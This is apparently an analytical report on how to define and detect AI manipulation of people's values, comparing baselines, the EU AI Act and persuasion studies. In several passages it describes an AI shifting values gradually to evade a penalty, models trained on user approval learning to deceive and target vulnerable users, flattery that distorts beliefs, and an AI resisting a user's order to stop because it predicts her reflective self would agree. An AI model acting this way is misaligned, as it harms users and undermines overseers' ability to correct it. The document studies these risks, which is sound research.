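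### Comparing with a one-minute pause

Harms's main fix is to shorten the comparison. He imagines an AI that tosses a quantum coin every minute and, with a probability of 1 in 10³⁰, freezes for that minute. The baseline is what the person would value now if the AI had just frozen, which is close to what they value when the AI isn't doing anything to them at that moment.

This helps with the shield. If the AI stops blocking the propagandist for one minute, he can hardly change her, so her values end up nearly the same with or without the pause. Over a year the AI makes a great difference to her values, but no single minute of blocking does. Harms says such an AI could build her a fortress on request. The pause also deals with the replacement, because nobody builds a new AI in a minute, and with a second manipulator who wouldn't have acted until Tuesday.

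But the same change also helps a patient manipulator. In the example, moving her chance of holding B from 0.1 to 0.9 all at once scores 4.8. If the AI instead moves it by 0.1 at a time, and we compare each step only with a pause at that step, the eight scores total about 0.22, and none is above 0.05. With eighty smaller steps, the total is about 0.02. Each comparison starts from values that the AI has already altered, so the AI can change her values by any amount and still pass easily if it goes slowly enough, as it does in the year of evening recommendations.

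Delayed effects are just as hard to detect. Suppose something the AI says on Monday doesn't change what a person wants until Friday. Pausing the AI on Monday wouldn't change her values at that moment, because the words haven't affected her yet, and pausing it on Friday would be too late. Comparing her values on Friday with what they would have been after a pause on Monday could also miss the influence, because the AI would probably have said the same thing a minute later, once the pause ended.

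Harms presented the pause as removing part of the problem. He also considered an extra penalty for manipulating her past and future selves. That penalty would have to use a comparison over a longer period, and the longer the period, the more the propagandist and the replacement AI matter again.

### Protecting values but not plans

The other repair is to penalize the AI only for changing the person's values, not his plans, using Harms's distinction between the two. The penalty would then apply to stories that change how much he cares about pigs, but not to news that a shop has closed.

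This repair lets an AI give people a lot of useful information without penalty, but it also reduces the penalty for lying. If the AI tells Harms that an open shop is closed, he stays at home and his values stay the same, so similarity is still 1. Any penalty for the lie has to come from the other half of the formula, which measures his power. A false belief makes his actions a worse guide to what he wants, so it should reduce his power, say by 0.3 units, which gives the AI a score of 0.3. But the formula counts only the net change. If the AI also gives him money that adds 1 unit of power, the score is 0 and the lie is not penalized.

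Carroll and colleagues also point out that even if developers manage to model a person's beliefs separately from her preferences, they still have to stop the AI from scoring higher by making those beliefs worse. One option they mention is to judge every outcome as she would if her beliefs were correct. That would expose the lie about the shop, but someone would have to decide which beliefs are correct.

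The pig stories show how much still depends on the baseline. Harms added that the AI could tell the stories after all if some other pressure had pushed him away from the values he would have had without the AI. But this exception covers only pressures that the AI itself caused. If an advertiser had made him care less about pigs, the advertiser's influence would already be part of the baseline, so the AI could not correct it.

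Byrnes accepted that there was a middle ground between freezing people's plans and respecting what they would conclude after endless reflection, but he couldn't use it. He works on AIs whose learning would be loosely modelled on the human brain. He has some idea how to give them goals that are simple and concrete, or directly about people's feelings, but "Leave her deeper values alone but feel free to change her plans" is too abstract. He offered no opinion on whether this middle ground would work for language models.

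Dai objected more broadly that he had understood Harms's approach as a way to build safe AIs without first understanding human values, but it turned out to depend on an unsolved question about what it means to manipulate those values. Harms conceded that the AI would need a rough understanding of people's values to avoid disturbing them, but said that its developers wouldn't need a full theory of those values in advance. He would rely more on training examples than on the formula. Developers would choose a small set of familiar tasks, list what manipulation would look like in each, and train the AI to be passive everywhere else, then gradually relax that restriction. Dai worried that the examples would mix several ideas of manipulation and that luck would determine which one the AI learned. Starting with passivity at least means that early mistakes are more likely to make the AI useless than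 manipulative.

### How tastes would have drifted anyway

Recommender systems are a natural place to try the baseline because their users' tastes drift constantly. In 2022, Carroll and three colleagues proposed estimating the preference shifts that a recommender causes and penalising the unwanted ones, using people's natural shifts as a guide. Their 2024 paper defines the natural evolution of a person's evaluations as the probabilities of the different ways they could change, step by step, if the AI always did nothing. An AI influences the person if it changes those probabilities. Influence in this sense can be good or bad, so the lesson and the shield are not counterexamples to the definition.

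The difficulties return when the baseline becomes part of the AI's objective. Carroll and colleagues examine two ways of doing this. Their natural shifts rule scores each step by the evaluations she would have held at that time without the AI, weighted by their probabilities:

Σₜ Σ_*θ* *P*(*θ*ₜ = *θ* | *π*_noop) *R*_*θ*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

The constrained rule scores each step by the evaluations the person actually holds, but it allows only policies under which those evaluations change exactly as they would have without the AI.

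The natural shifts rule improves on scoring everything by the person's initial preferences, because it lets the person grow. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI meets him, and would lose interest at the next step if left alone. If the AI scores its actions by his initial preferences, it keeps him a conspiracy theorist forever. Under the natural shifts rule, it shows him one more conspiracy theory and then stops, because from then on it scores its actions by what Bob would want if he had been left alone and lost interest.

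If she wouldn't have changed without the AI, however, the two rules are identical, and the natural shifts rule has all the faults of the initial one. The results for the paper's main examples are:

| Person | Natural shifts rule | Constrained rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, with his original outlook | The AI leaves him alone | The AI leaves him alone |
| Derek, who wants to be a poet | It pushes him into a life he will hate | It leaves him alone |
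| The user who might get clickbait | It shows him clickbait | It shows him real news |
| Diana, tired on the couch | It lets her rest | It lets her rest |
| Charlie, who drinks too little water | It makes him anxious so that he drinks more | It leaves him alone |

The natural shifts rule gives an especially odd result for clickbait. As before, suppose the user scores real news at 5 and clickbait at 8, but scores everything at 2 once clickbait has disillusioned him. The rule uses the scores he would have given if he had never seen clickbait. He would have stayed trusting, so the rule keeps scoring clickbait at 8 and leaves out the damage to his trust. Over ten steps, the AI gets 80 points for clickbait and 50 for news, while the actual user gets only 8 + 9 × 2 = 26 from the clickbait.

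The result is even stranger when the AI shields her from the propagandist, who would otherwise have made her love his newspaper. The natural shifts rule scores her week by the values he would have given her, so the AI has a reason to bring her the newspaper every morning, even though she can't stand it.

The constrained rule avoids most of these results because it lets the AI do very little. Carroll and colleagues say that it may be too conservative to be practical, and that under either rule the AI gives up on helping people improve beyond what they would have managed alone. The constrained rule would forbid the lesson and also forbid blocking the propagandist, since the AI has to preserve the changes he would have caused.

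Both rules also require someone to define "doing nothing", even though a recommender always has to show something. Carroll and colleagues treat real news as the inactive choice in their clickbait example, because they expect a site ranking posts by users' votes would show it by default. They admit this is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, the natural user would be the disillusioned one, and the constrained rule would forbid an AI from keeping his trust by showing him real news. They still think the baseline is useful for analysing AI systems in theory, and suggest that developers should be especially careful about influence wherever inaction is hard to define.

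### The comparison in European law

The European Union has put a version of this comparison into law. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits certain AI systems that lead people to take a decision they "would not have otherwise taken". The system must also use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The result must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

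The law's extra conditions avoid the worst mistakes of Harms's formula. An honest philosophy lesson changes what the student decides to do with her money, but it doesn't impair her ability to decide, and neither does blocking a propagandist. The word "otherwise" also suggests a better baseline than the absence of AI. It most naturally refers to the decision she would have made without the manipulative technique. We would then compare the lesson with only the five favourable facts to the honest lesson with all ten, instead of to no lesson.

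But this baseline works only if we can already recognise a manipulative technique. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, which don't bind the courts, distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. Comparing the person's decision with what they would otherwise have decided therefore shows whether the technique made a difference, but we need a separate test to judge whether it was manipulative.

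The law also covers decisions and behaviour but not preferances, although *Strengthening the EU AI Act* had argued for including them. Making someone love free videos is therefore not in itself a breach. A regulator would have to point to a decision that followed from the conditioning and to significant harm. One weekend of watching videos is unlikely to qualify, but a year of such weekends might if she lost her job or her health as a result. The Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time in a passage on systems that exploit vulnerable people.

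Pre-emption could cause trouble here as well. A company accused of manipulating a customer into a purchase might argue that she would have bought the same thing anyway, because a rival's app would have manipulated her into it. Courts already face this argument in other areas of law. When two people independently start fires and either fire alone would have burned down a house, many courts hold both liable, even though each can truthfully say that the house would have burned anyway.

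## Comparison with what the person would conclude on reflection

The no-AI baseline includes whatever would have happened to the person without the AI, such as being won over by a propagandist or never learning something that only the AI would have taught her. Developers could instead compare her with a version of herself who has plenty of time to think, good information and nobody pressing her for an answer. Influence is then counsel if it moves her towards what that version would conclude, and manipulation if it moves her away. Byrnes describes this reflective baseline, with infinite time to think, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He finds it worth considering, but again too abstract for him to build into brain-like AIs.

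### Closer or further away

Suppose we could measure how much she cares about future generations on a scale from 0 to 10. She is at 1 on Monday and would be at 6 after ideal reflection. A lesson that takes her to 5 leaves her 1 point from her reflective view instead of 5, so it counts as counsel, whereas the no-AI baseline penalised it as heavily as the conditioning. The reflective baseline also lets the AI block the propagandist, unless he is promoting views she would reach on reflection. The conditioning counts as manipulation under this baseline, unless she would prefer free videos to the sea after long thought.

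But the distance doesn't depend on how the AI moved her. A lesson with only the five favourable facts might take her to 9, which is still closer to 6 than she was on Monday. An AI that rewired her brain overnight to put her at exactly 6 would get a perfect result. To rule this out, the AI would have to compare her values before and after, and also consider what she would think, on reflection, of each of its acts, including the rewiring.

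Byrnes wonders whether comparing an AI's influence with what the person would conclude on reflection is still a way to define manipulation, or a different goal for alignment. An AI that knew what the person would conclude about everything could pursue those conclusions directly, and would hardly need a concept of manipulation.

### Advice from a better-informed self

Philosophers developed a similar idea to explain what is good for a person. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and longs for milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk will make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. On an ideal-adviser theory like Railton's, a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want them to want. Lonnie can therefore be wrong about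 his own good by a standard that doesn't depend on anyone else's tastes.

Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a fully informed adviser may be impossible. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To compare the lives a person could lead, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside.
2. Some lives look that way only to someone with a particular character, and perhaps only to someone who hasn't experienced the others.
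3. Nobody can have all these characters at once, and living the lives one after another would change the adviser along the way.
4. So the adviser either lacks full information or has become so different that it is unclear why her opinion should count for the original person.

The objection is weak in Lonnie's case, because his adviser needs only a few facts about dehydration. It matters much more for the lesson, which could lead someone to give away her savings and live quite differently.

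Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) that even if we can make sense of ideal reflection, there are many ways to idealise a person. She could think alone for a century, argue with friends for a decade or first improve her memory, and each might leave her with different values. Facts about her as she is now may not settle which result counts. Carlsmith suggests that people may sometimes have to choose their values instead of discovering them. If so, an AI that picks the procedure for her is already influencing the result.

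Byrnes asks what would happen if infinite time to reflect drove someone mad, and how many people would reach true beliefs by reflecting. Suppose that Bob, the conspiracy theorist, would use any extra time to find more arguments for his theory. Showing him good evidence against it would then count as manipulation, because it would move him away from the conclusion he would eventually reach. Developers could define the baseline as reflection with good evidence and an open mind, but it would then depend on their view of which evidence is good and whose mind is open.

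### Giving one evaluation the last word

Carroll and colleagues include this approach among their eight scoring rules. Under *privileged reward*, someone decides that one evaluation *θ** is the correct one, and the AI maximises

Σₜ *R*_*θ**(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

One candidate for *θ** comes from Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were.

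The rule can give different answers for Bob and for Diana, the tired woman with the AI trainer, although their cases have the same numbers. The AI leaves Bob alone if the developers privilege his original self, and it gets Diana off the couch if they privilege her energised self. But this works only because the developers have already judged which self to trust. If they privileged the altered Bob, the AI would convert him. Carroll and colleagues point out that a general-purpose assistant would meet far too many such conflicts for anyone to settle by hand.

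The developers could try to learn *θ** from the person's behaviour, correcting for her mistakes. However, an AI that assumes people mostly do what serves their goals may infer that a bad chess player is trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues cite results showing that people's biases can't, in general, be separated from what they want using behaviour alone. The alternative is to put her in a state where her answers contain no mistakes. In 1952, Roderick Firth wrote that an ideal observer would have to be omniscient, and the developers can't make her omniscient.

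An AI that scores outcomes by *θ** can also move a person away from *θ**. Suppose Derek would still want to be a poet after any amount of reflection. The AI pushes him into poetry, as his reflective self wants, and he comes to hate it. The AI has done as well as it could under the privileged rule, but it has manipulated him under the test of whether a person moves closer to *θ** or further away, because he no longer values what he would value on reflection. Anyone who adopts the reflective baseline therefore has to decide whether the AI should give people what their reflective selves want for them or help them think as their reflective selves do.

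A more cautious option is to give the reflective self only a veto. ParetoUD allows an action only if no possible self does worse than with no AI, and Carroll and colleagues note that these selves could also include ones the person can never become. This would help Charlie, whose AI is allowed to frighten him into drinking more water because every Charlie it can produce prefers more water. A reflective Charlie who objected to being frightened could block the plan, but he couldn't authorise a plan that another Charlie rejected. If the AI misjudged what he would think, it might miss a chance to help, but the mistake could not give it permission to change him.

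### Consulting every future self

The Alignment Research Center's proposal, mentioned earlier as a way to repair approval after the fact, replaces one idealised self with many possible ones. The centre's report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), is mainly about honesty. It considers an AI that predicts what cameras will show. The AI may have information that someone has tampered with a camera, even though the picture looks fine, and the report explores ways to train it to disclose such things.

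An appendix on subtle manipulation has the AI use honest answers when it consults the selves that its possible actions would produce. A reader of Byrnes's essay who summarised the proposal understands each of these long-term selves as the end of a chain of short steps that the person takes. On Monday she chooses whose judgment to trust on Tuesday, usually her own after another day's thought, but possibly that of another person or an AI she trusts more. Whoever she chooses then chooses for Wednesday, and so on. Nobody has to imagine infinite reflection all at once, and she can ignore selves who have plainly gone mad.

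The proposal rejects the paperclip advertisement only if most of these selves never saw it. If one of the AI's 1,000 possible actions shows it to her, 999 selves can outvote the one it persuaded. But if 900 of the 1,000 actions included some version of the advertisement, 900 selves would approve. The developers therefore need a sensible way to weight the actions instead of counting each one equally.

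In another version of the reader's example about cats and dogs, the AI can offer her a long series of experiences, each of which moves her towards one or the other. The first moves her by ½, the second by ¼, and the *t*-th by 1/2ᵗ. Since ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to ½, all the later experiences together can move her no further than the first did. If the first favours cats, the rest can't take her past her starting point towards dogs.

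After three experiences, there are eight possible selves, who have moved by ⅛, ⅜, ⅝ or ⅞ in one direction or the other. If they all have equal weight, they average out to where she started, which gives the AI little room to push her. Now suppose that experiences favouring cats are simpler to arrange and get three-quarters of the weight at every step. Over a long series, the average moves towards cats by

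(¾ − ¼) × (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = ½

Only the weights have changed between the two calculations, and the developers have no obviously neutral way to choose them.

Another reader thought that aggregation could avoid path dependence if it included only the futures that should count. The person's values would determine which futures those are, and the combined values she holds in those futures would then revise the list, until the list and the values agreed. This process may have more than one stable result. If she starts by including only futures in which she keeps her religious faith, their combined values will probably support that list. The same could happen just as easily if she started with futures in which she loses her faith.

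The honest AI also has limits, because Christiano and colleagues hope for truthful answers only to fairly clear questions. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a central example of what the AI should report is a thief quickly swapping a diamond for a fake, but not someone replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years. "Is the world full of paperclips?" is a clear question, like whether the diamond was swapped, while whether ten years of small influences have left her judgment intact is more like the case of gradual replacement.

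The reader who summarised the proposal expected terrible results if extremely intelligent AIs deferred only to future humans, but thought that in practice people could hand over to a well-aligned AI before then. The same reader recalled that at least one person who studied the sketch further came to doubt it was sufficient. Even when the proposal works, the person may feel less powerful than she would if the AI consulted only the self its action would produce. The AI does what she would fairly reliably approve of, whatever she tells it today.

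### Changes of mind that she would trust

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, looks at how a change of mind comes about. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, he starts from a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed for how people should regard their own future opinions:

P_now(*A* | P_later(*A*) = *x*) = *x*

If she learned today that she would be 80% confident of *A* on Friday, she should be 80% confident of it now. Her confidence today should also equal the average of the levels she might have on Friday, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks she is equally likely to be 90% or 30% confident on Friday, she should be 60% confident today.

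The principle has exceptions. People shouldn't defer to their future selves a year from now about what they had for lunch yesterday, because by then they will have forgotten. They also have reason to distrust opinions they form while dreaming, exhausted or drunk, or after someone has deceived them. Demski calls a change of mind legitimate if it comes from a process to which the principle applies, and he extends this to changes in desire. Many people refuse heroin even though they expect to enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change in desire as legitimate. He thinks they would avoid a manipulative AI for the same reason.

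On Monday, before the one-sided lesson begins, the AI tells her that the lesson will leave her 97% confident that people today can do much for future generations. If she trusts the lesson, she should become 97% confident as soon as she hears this. If she stays at even odds, she is treating the lesson as illegitimate. This test differs from asking for her consent, because she might agree to hear a one-sided case and still not defer to the opinion it will give her, just as she might agree to an evening of drinking but not to signing contracts afterward.

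People can be wrong about what to trust. A member of a sect may distrust any opinion she would form by reading outside books, and trust whatever she would believe after a month with the sect's leader. Demski therefore distinguishes the processes people endorse from those they should endorse. An AI that searched for whatever people would endorse most strongly would probably find ways to exploit their mistakes. He uses "legitimacy" for the ideal that their endorsement aims at. He expects it to be as complex as human values, and lists dozens of contributing features, including valid logic, credible assumptions, a fair hearing for rival hypotheses, and reasoning that nobody steered towards a particular conclusion.

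Byrnes replied that "legitimate" was probably a better word than "not manipulative" for this mixture of desires about how to learn from an AI, though not an exact definition. A reader of Demski's essay added that people have conflicting ideas of legitimacy, which can lead to conclusions they would each reject. Someone may trust the conclusions she reaches in both prayer and debate, but have no agreed way to settle a conflict between them. The reader thought we could only make choices that seem legitimate one at a time, and accept that slightly different standards would have led us to a different result.

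The idea is useful for training even without a definition. Suppose an AI treats people's future corrections as evidence about what it should do now. If it expects them to say on Wednesday that it should have shut down on Tuesday, it shuts down on Tuesday. But if it trusted every correction, it could manipulate people into praising it and count the praise as evidence that it had acted well. Demski would train it to discount any feedback obtained by manipulation. The AI would then learn nothing from such praise, so it would have no reason to manipulate people to get it.

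He also suggests training a fast AI on how people's opinions change over time, then having it predict the results of a slow but trustworthy process of human thought. This is a practical version of the reflective baseline that uses a real process instead of an infinite one. The AI's predictions are most reliable for questions that people have had time to think through, and hardest to check for questions that would take them decades.

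### Acting on conclusions she hasn't reached

Byrnes asks whether an AI guided by people's reflective conclusions would resist correction today. If it is sure that a user would eventually agree with its plan, it may treat her order to stop as a mistake she hasn't noticed yet. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers could ignore people's actual wishes, and even oppress them, in the name of their "real" selves. An AI might have better evidence about those selves than any ruler did, but a person could check its forecast only by doing the reflection herself. Even if the AI forecast correctly for 90% of a million users, acting on every forecast would push 100,000 people towards conclusions they would never have reached.

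A defender of ideal advisers could answer that a wise adviser would often want the actual person to decide for herself. Railton's theory allows this, because it is based on what the adviser would want for the person as she is now. But unless the AI must also obey her, she gets to decide only as long as the AI predicts that her reflective self would want her to.

It is safer if predictions about reflection can restrict the AI but can't authorise it to act. The AI could decline to help with something it thought the person would regret, and explain why, but it would need the person's agreement before changing anything. The reader of Byrnes's essay who wanted to limit how far ahead AIs plan their influence would go further, and let AIs guide people's reflection only on some factual matters. This reader also worries that reflection is unpredictable and poorly specified, but sees this mainly as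 a limit on any attempt to idealise values, with or without AI.

In the lesson, the AI can then concentrate on the conditions for the student's reflection, because it can observe those but has to guess her conclusion. It can teach all ten facts, give the best objections, leave her time to think and encourage her to talk to people who disagree. If two students finish the same fair lesson with opposite views, the AI hasn't manipulated either of them. But if both would have reached the same conclusion after a thousand years of reflection, a test based only on distance from that conclusion might count one of them as manipulated.

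The versions of the criterion differ most on the exercise wish. Suppose that after ideal reflection she would love exercise and would consider her distrust of being altered exaggerated. If only her distance from her reflective self matters, the AI may rearrange her brain on Monday night, since this brings her closer to that self, which wouldn't object. Demski's test is whether, on Monday, she would trust the resulting enthusiasm. She would probably trust it if it came from a month of running, because running is a good way to find out whether she likes it, but not if it appeared overnight. The AI can therefore suggest some short runs and explain why it thinks her distrust is exaggerated. If she hates the runs and still refuses the alteration, it has to leave her as she is, even if it is right about what she would eventually have chosen.

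## What studies of AI systems show about lasting influence

The Monday-to-Friday cases assume that an AI can change what someone thinks or wants, and that the change lasts long enough to matter. Researchers have good evidence that an AI can cause such changes, but they know much less about whether the changes last, because most experiments measure the effect as soon as the conversation ends.

### How long persuasion lasts

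Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report an unusually long follow-up in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. The AI still moved participants 4.6 points further than these debaters did.

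In September 2026, the researchers asked participants for their ratings again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, and 2,782 replied. These are the effects compared with the control group, in points:

| Persuader | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

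The AI's effect had shrunk by about 85%. The remaining effect was small but probably real, although the researchers hadn't registered a plan for the follow-up in advance.

Earlier follow-ups were shorter. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) followed up after one month, and *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) after two. *Just the Facts* (2026) replicates the immediate effect on conspiracy beliefs with a control group. Average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 out of 100 among people who talked to the AI, and by 1.4 points in the control group. A single tailored message also lowered belief, by about 10 points more than the control condition did, so the AI didn't need to build a relationship first.

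The studies differ in both topic and delay, so it would be risky to conclude that corrections of conspiracy theories last while political persuasion fades. A lasting effect also may not be a good one. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, as it did with Bob.

All these studies measured beliefs or attitudes, and an attitude to a policy mixes beliefs with values. The evidence points mostly to a change in beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a persuader's effect closely tracked how many checkable claims it made. The AI made about 37 per conversation. When they limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

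Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and when more of the claims were false, listeners were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People therefore can't be expected to notice when a lesson is misleading, even if the AI is open about its purpose.

### Moral judgments two weeks later

One small experiment comes closer to measuring values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their rating, and four with a neutral chatbot. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of them rated the acts again.

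When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot went from 5.58 to 5.55 and then 5.38. Over the whole period, ratings dropped 0.67 points with persuasion and 0.20 without. Among the 26 people whom the chatbot also pushed towards strictness, ratings of those acts rose from 3.19 to 4.67.

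The chatbot argued for lower ratings when people's first ratings were high, and for higher ratings when they were low. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people rate something twice, so some of the change may not be due to the chatbot. The neutral conversations covered acts with both high and low ratings, so drift in opposite directions could have cancelled out in that group. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule this out, but a control group of acts with equally extreme ratings would be more convincing.

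Their claim that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks is also doubtful, since the change between the second and third ratings wasn't statistically significant. They infer that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since people can like someone who is obviously trying to persuade them. A lower rating also may not reflect new values, because the participant may have thought of an innocent explanation for the manager's decision.

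### Donations, advice and mood

A study that measures only people's opinions after they talk to an AI can miss changes in what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 people, which showed that AI could get people to sign real petitions and donate to charity. In one case, it raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. But the researchers found no correlation between the AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour.

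In one test from the experiments comparing AI with expert persuaders, participants received £1 and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect either effect.

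The original donations were still gone, however. An influence that fades within a week can have a permanent effect if the person makes an irreversible choice in the meantime. Someone who gives away her savings, for example, doesn't get them back when she loses interest two days later.

Studies of repeated use have mostly measured feelings and attitudes. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long randomised trial of AIs that either sought or avoided a relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points, but the benefit shrank with repetition and their psychological and social health didn't improve. A high rating at the end of a conversation would therefore have been misleading about the AI's effect over the month.

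In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people ask an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. For some participants the AI remembered earlier conversations, for others it had a summary of a survey they had filled in, and for the rest it had no information about them. How close people felt to the AI depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. The researchers also measured whether participants regretted what they had disclosed, and studies rarely measure such later disapproval.

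Everyone in that trial used an AI, so it can compare a personalised assistant with a generic one but cannot directly estimate how people would have changed over five days without either. This matters for another of its findings, that seeking advice from AI can affect people's willingness to seek it from humans. Someone who stops asking her friends for advice has changed her plans, and in time she may have fewer friends to ask. Five days is too short to observe that loss of resources.

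### Regret in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. In experiments, by contrast, researchers assign people to talk to an AI and choose the topics. To protect privacy, Sharma, McCain and colleagues used language models to rate the Claude conversations and summarise the patterns.

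They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. This differs from a loss of power as this report uses the term. A prisoner who sees her situation clearly and acts on her own values could count as empowered in their sense, though she can't leave. They also don't count lost skills as disempowering unless a person needs them to perceive accurately, judge authentically or act on her values. The programmer who can solve fewer problems alone after a year with an AI might therefore not count as disempowered.

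A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. They also looked for signs that distortion had happened, including in conversations with only moderate potential.

| What might be distorted | A severe case | How often severe cases occurred | Signs that distortion had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
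| Value judgments | The person systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The person leaves many decisions to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The risk to people's beliefs came mostly from the AI flattering them by agreeing with them. It rarely made things up. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe disempowerment potential, about 8%, compared with less than 1% for software development. At 100 million conversations a day, even an outcome with a rate of 0.048% would occur in 48,000 conversations daily.

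The researchers compared these outcomes with users' approval by analysing more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential were more likely than average to get a thumbs up. Approval was also above average when there were signs that the person had actually adopted false beliefs, but it was well below average when there were signs of distorted value judgments or actions.

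Part of that difference comes from how the researchers defined the signs. They often identified a distorted action by the user's regret, such as saying "it wasn't me" about a message the AI had drafted, and people who regret a conversation naturally rate it badly. The result for false beliefs is more informative. Most people who had adopted a distorted belief went on believing it, which fits the worry that approval ratings can't reveal an influence the person hasn't noticed.

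The study provides little evidence about delayed effects. It analyzed each conversation separately, so it counted regret only if the person came back to the same conversation to express it. People's values could therefore have changed even though the study found no distorted values in the week's sample. The study also had no comparison group without AI, and some of the people who regretted sending a message might have written an equally bad one on their own.

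### Training on people's approval

If users approve of conversations that distort their beliefs, an AI trained on that approval may learn to have more such conversations. Williams and Carroll (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models to get positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

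This experiment shows that the influence incentive can affect what a trained model does. It doesn't show how often real people would fall for the tactics, or whether they would still be affected a month later. It also involved training directly on users' ratings, and companies can train their assistants in other ways.

Sharma and colleagues ran a more recent and milder test. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from an AI, generated up to 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to pick among them. A preference model predicts which replies people would favour, and developers use it as a reward in training. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It selected disempowering replies about as often as random selection would have, so it neither encouraged them much nor filtered them out. The result is only mildly reassuring, because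 picking the best of 32 replies is weaker optimisation than full training.

### Tactics that fail and influence without tactics

Testers can also look for manipulative behaviour before an AI has changed anyone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for a policy, an investment or a food supplement. One version was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Another had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to deceive. A comparison group read information cards that also favoured one side.

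In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the AI's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics when it had been told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it hadn't. Yet the two versions changed people's opinions of the policies by about the same amount, and both changed them more than the cards did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. In the supplement conversations, the AI that hadn't been told to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences.

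The number of manipulative tactics an AI uses doesn't predict how much it will change people, and a large change doesn't prove that it used them. Akbulut and colleagues treat using the tactics and changing people as separate harms, so an AI that tries to frighten someone and fails has still done something wrong. They measured beliefs and actions in the same session, including whether participants would sign a petition or give up part of a small bonus. Because the comparison cards were also one-sided, the study estimates what the AI adds to slanted reading. It can't show what people would have thought after reading balanced material.

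*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) is a cheaper test that uses no human participants. Language models simulate users' questions and grade an assistant's replies on six kinds of behaviour that support people's agency. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, which is a reason to report that score separately from the overall one. The test doesn't measure whether an assistant's replies would have a later effect on a real person.

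### One person's missing week

A randomised control group solves part of the problem with the no-AI baseline. Let *Y*₁ be the rating a person would give on Friday if an AI talked to her on Monday, and *Y*₀ the rating she would give if it didn't. The AI's effect on her is *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, but she lives through only one version of the week. If researchers assign many people at random, the two groups are alike on average, and the difference between their average ratings estimates the average effect:

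E[*Y*₁ − *Y*₀] = E[*Y*₁] − E[*Y*₀]

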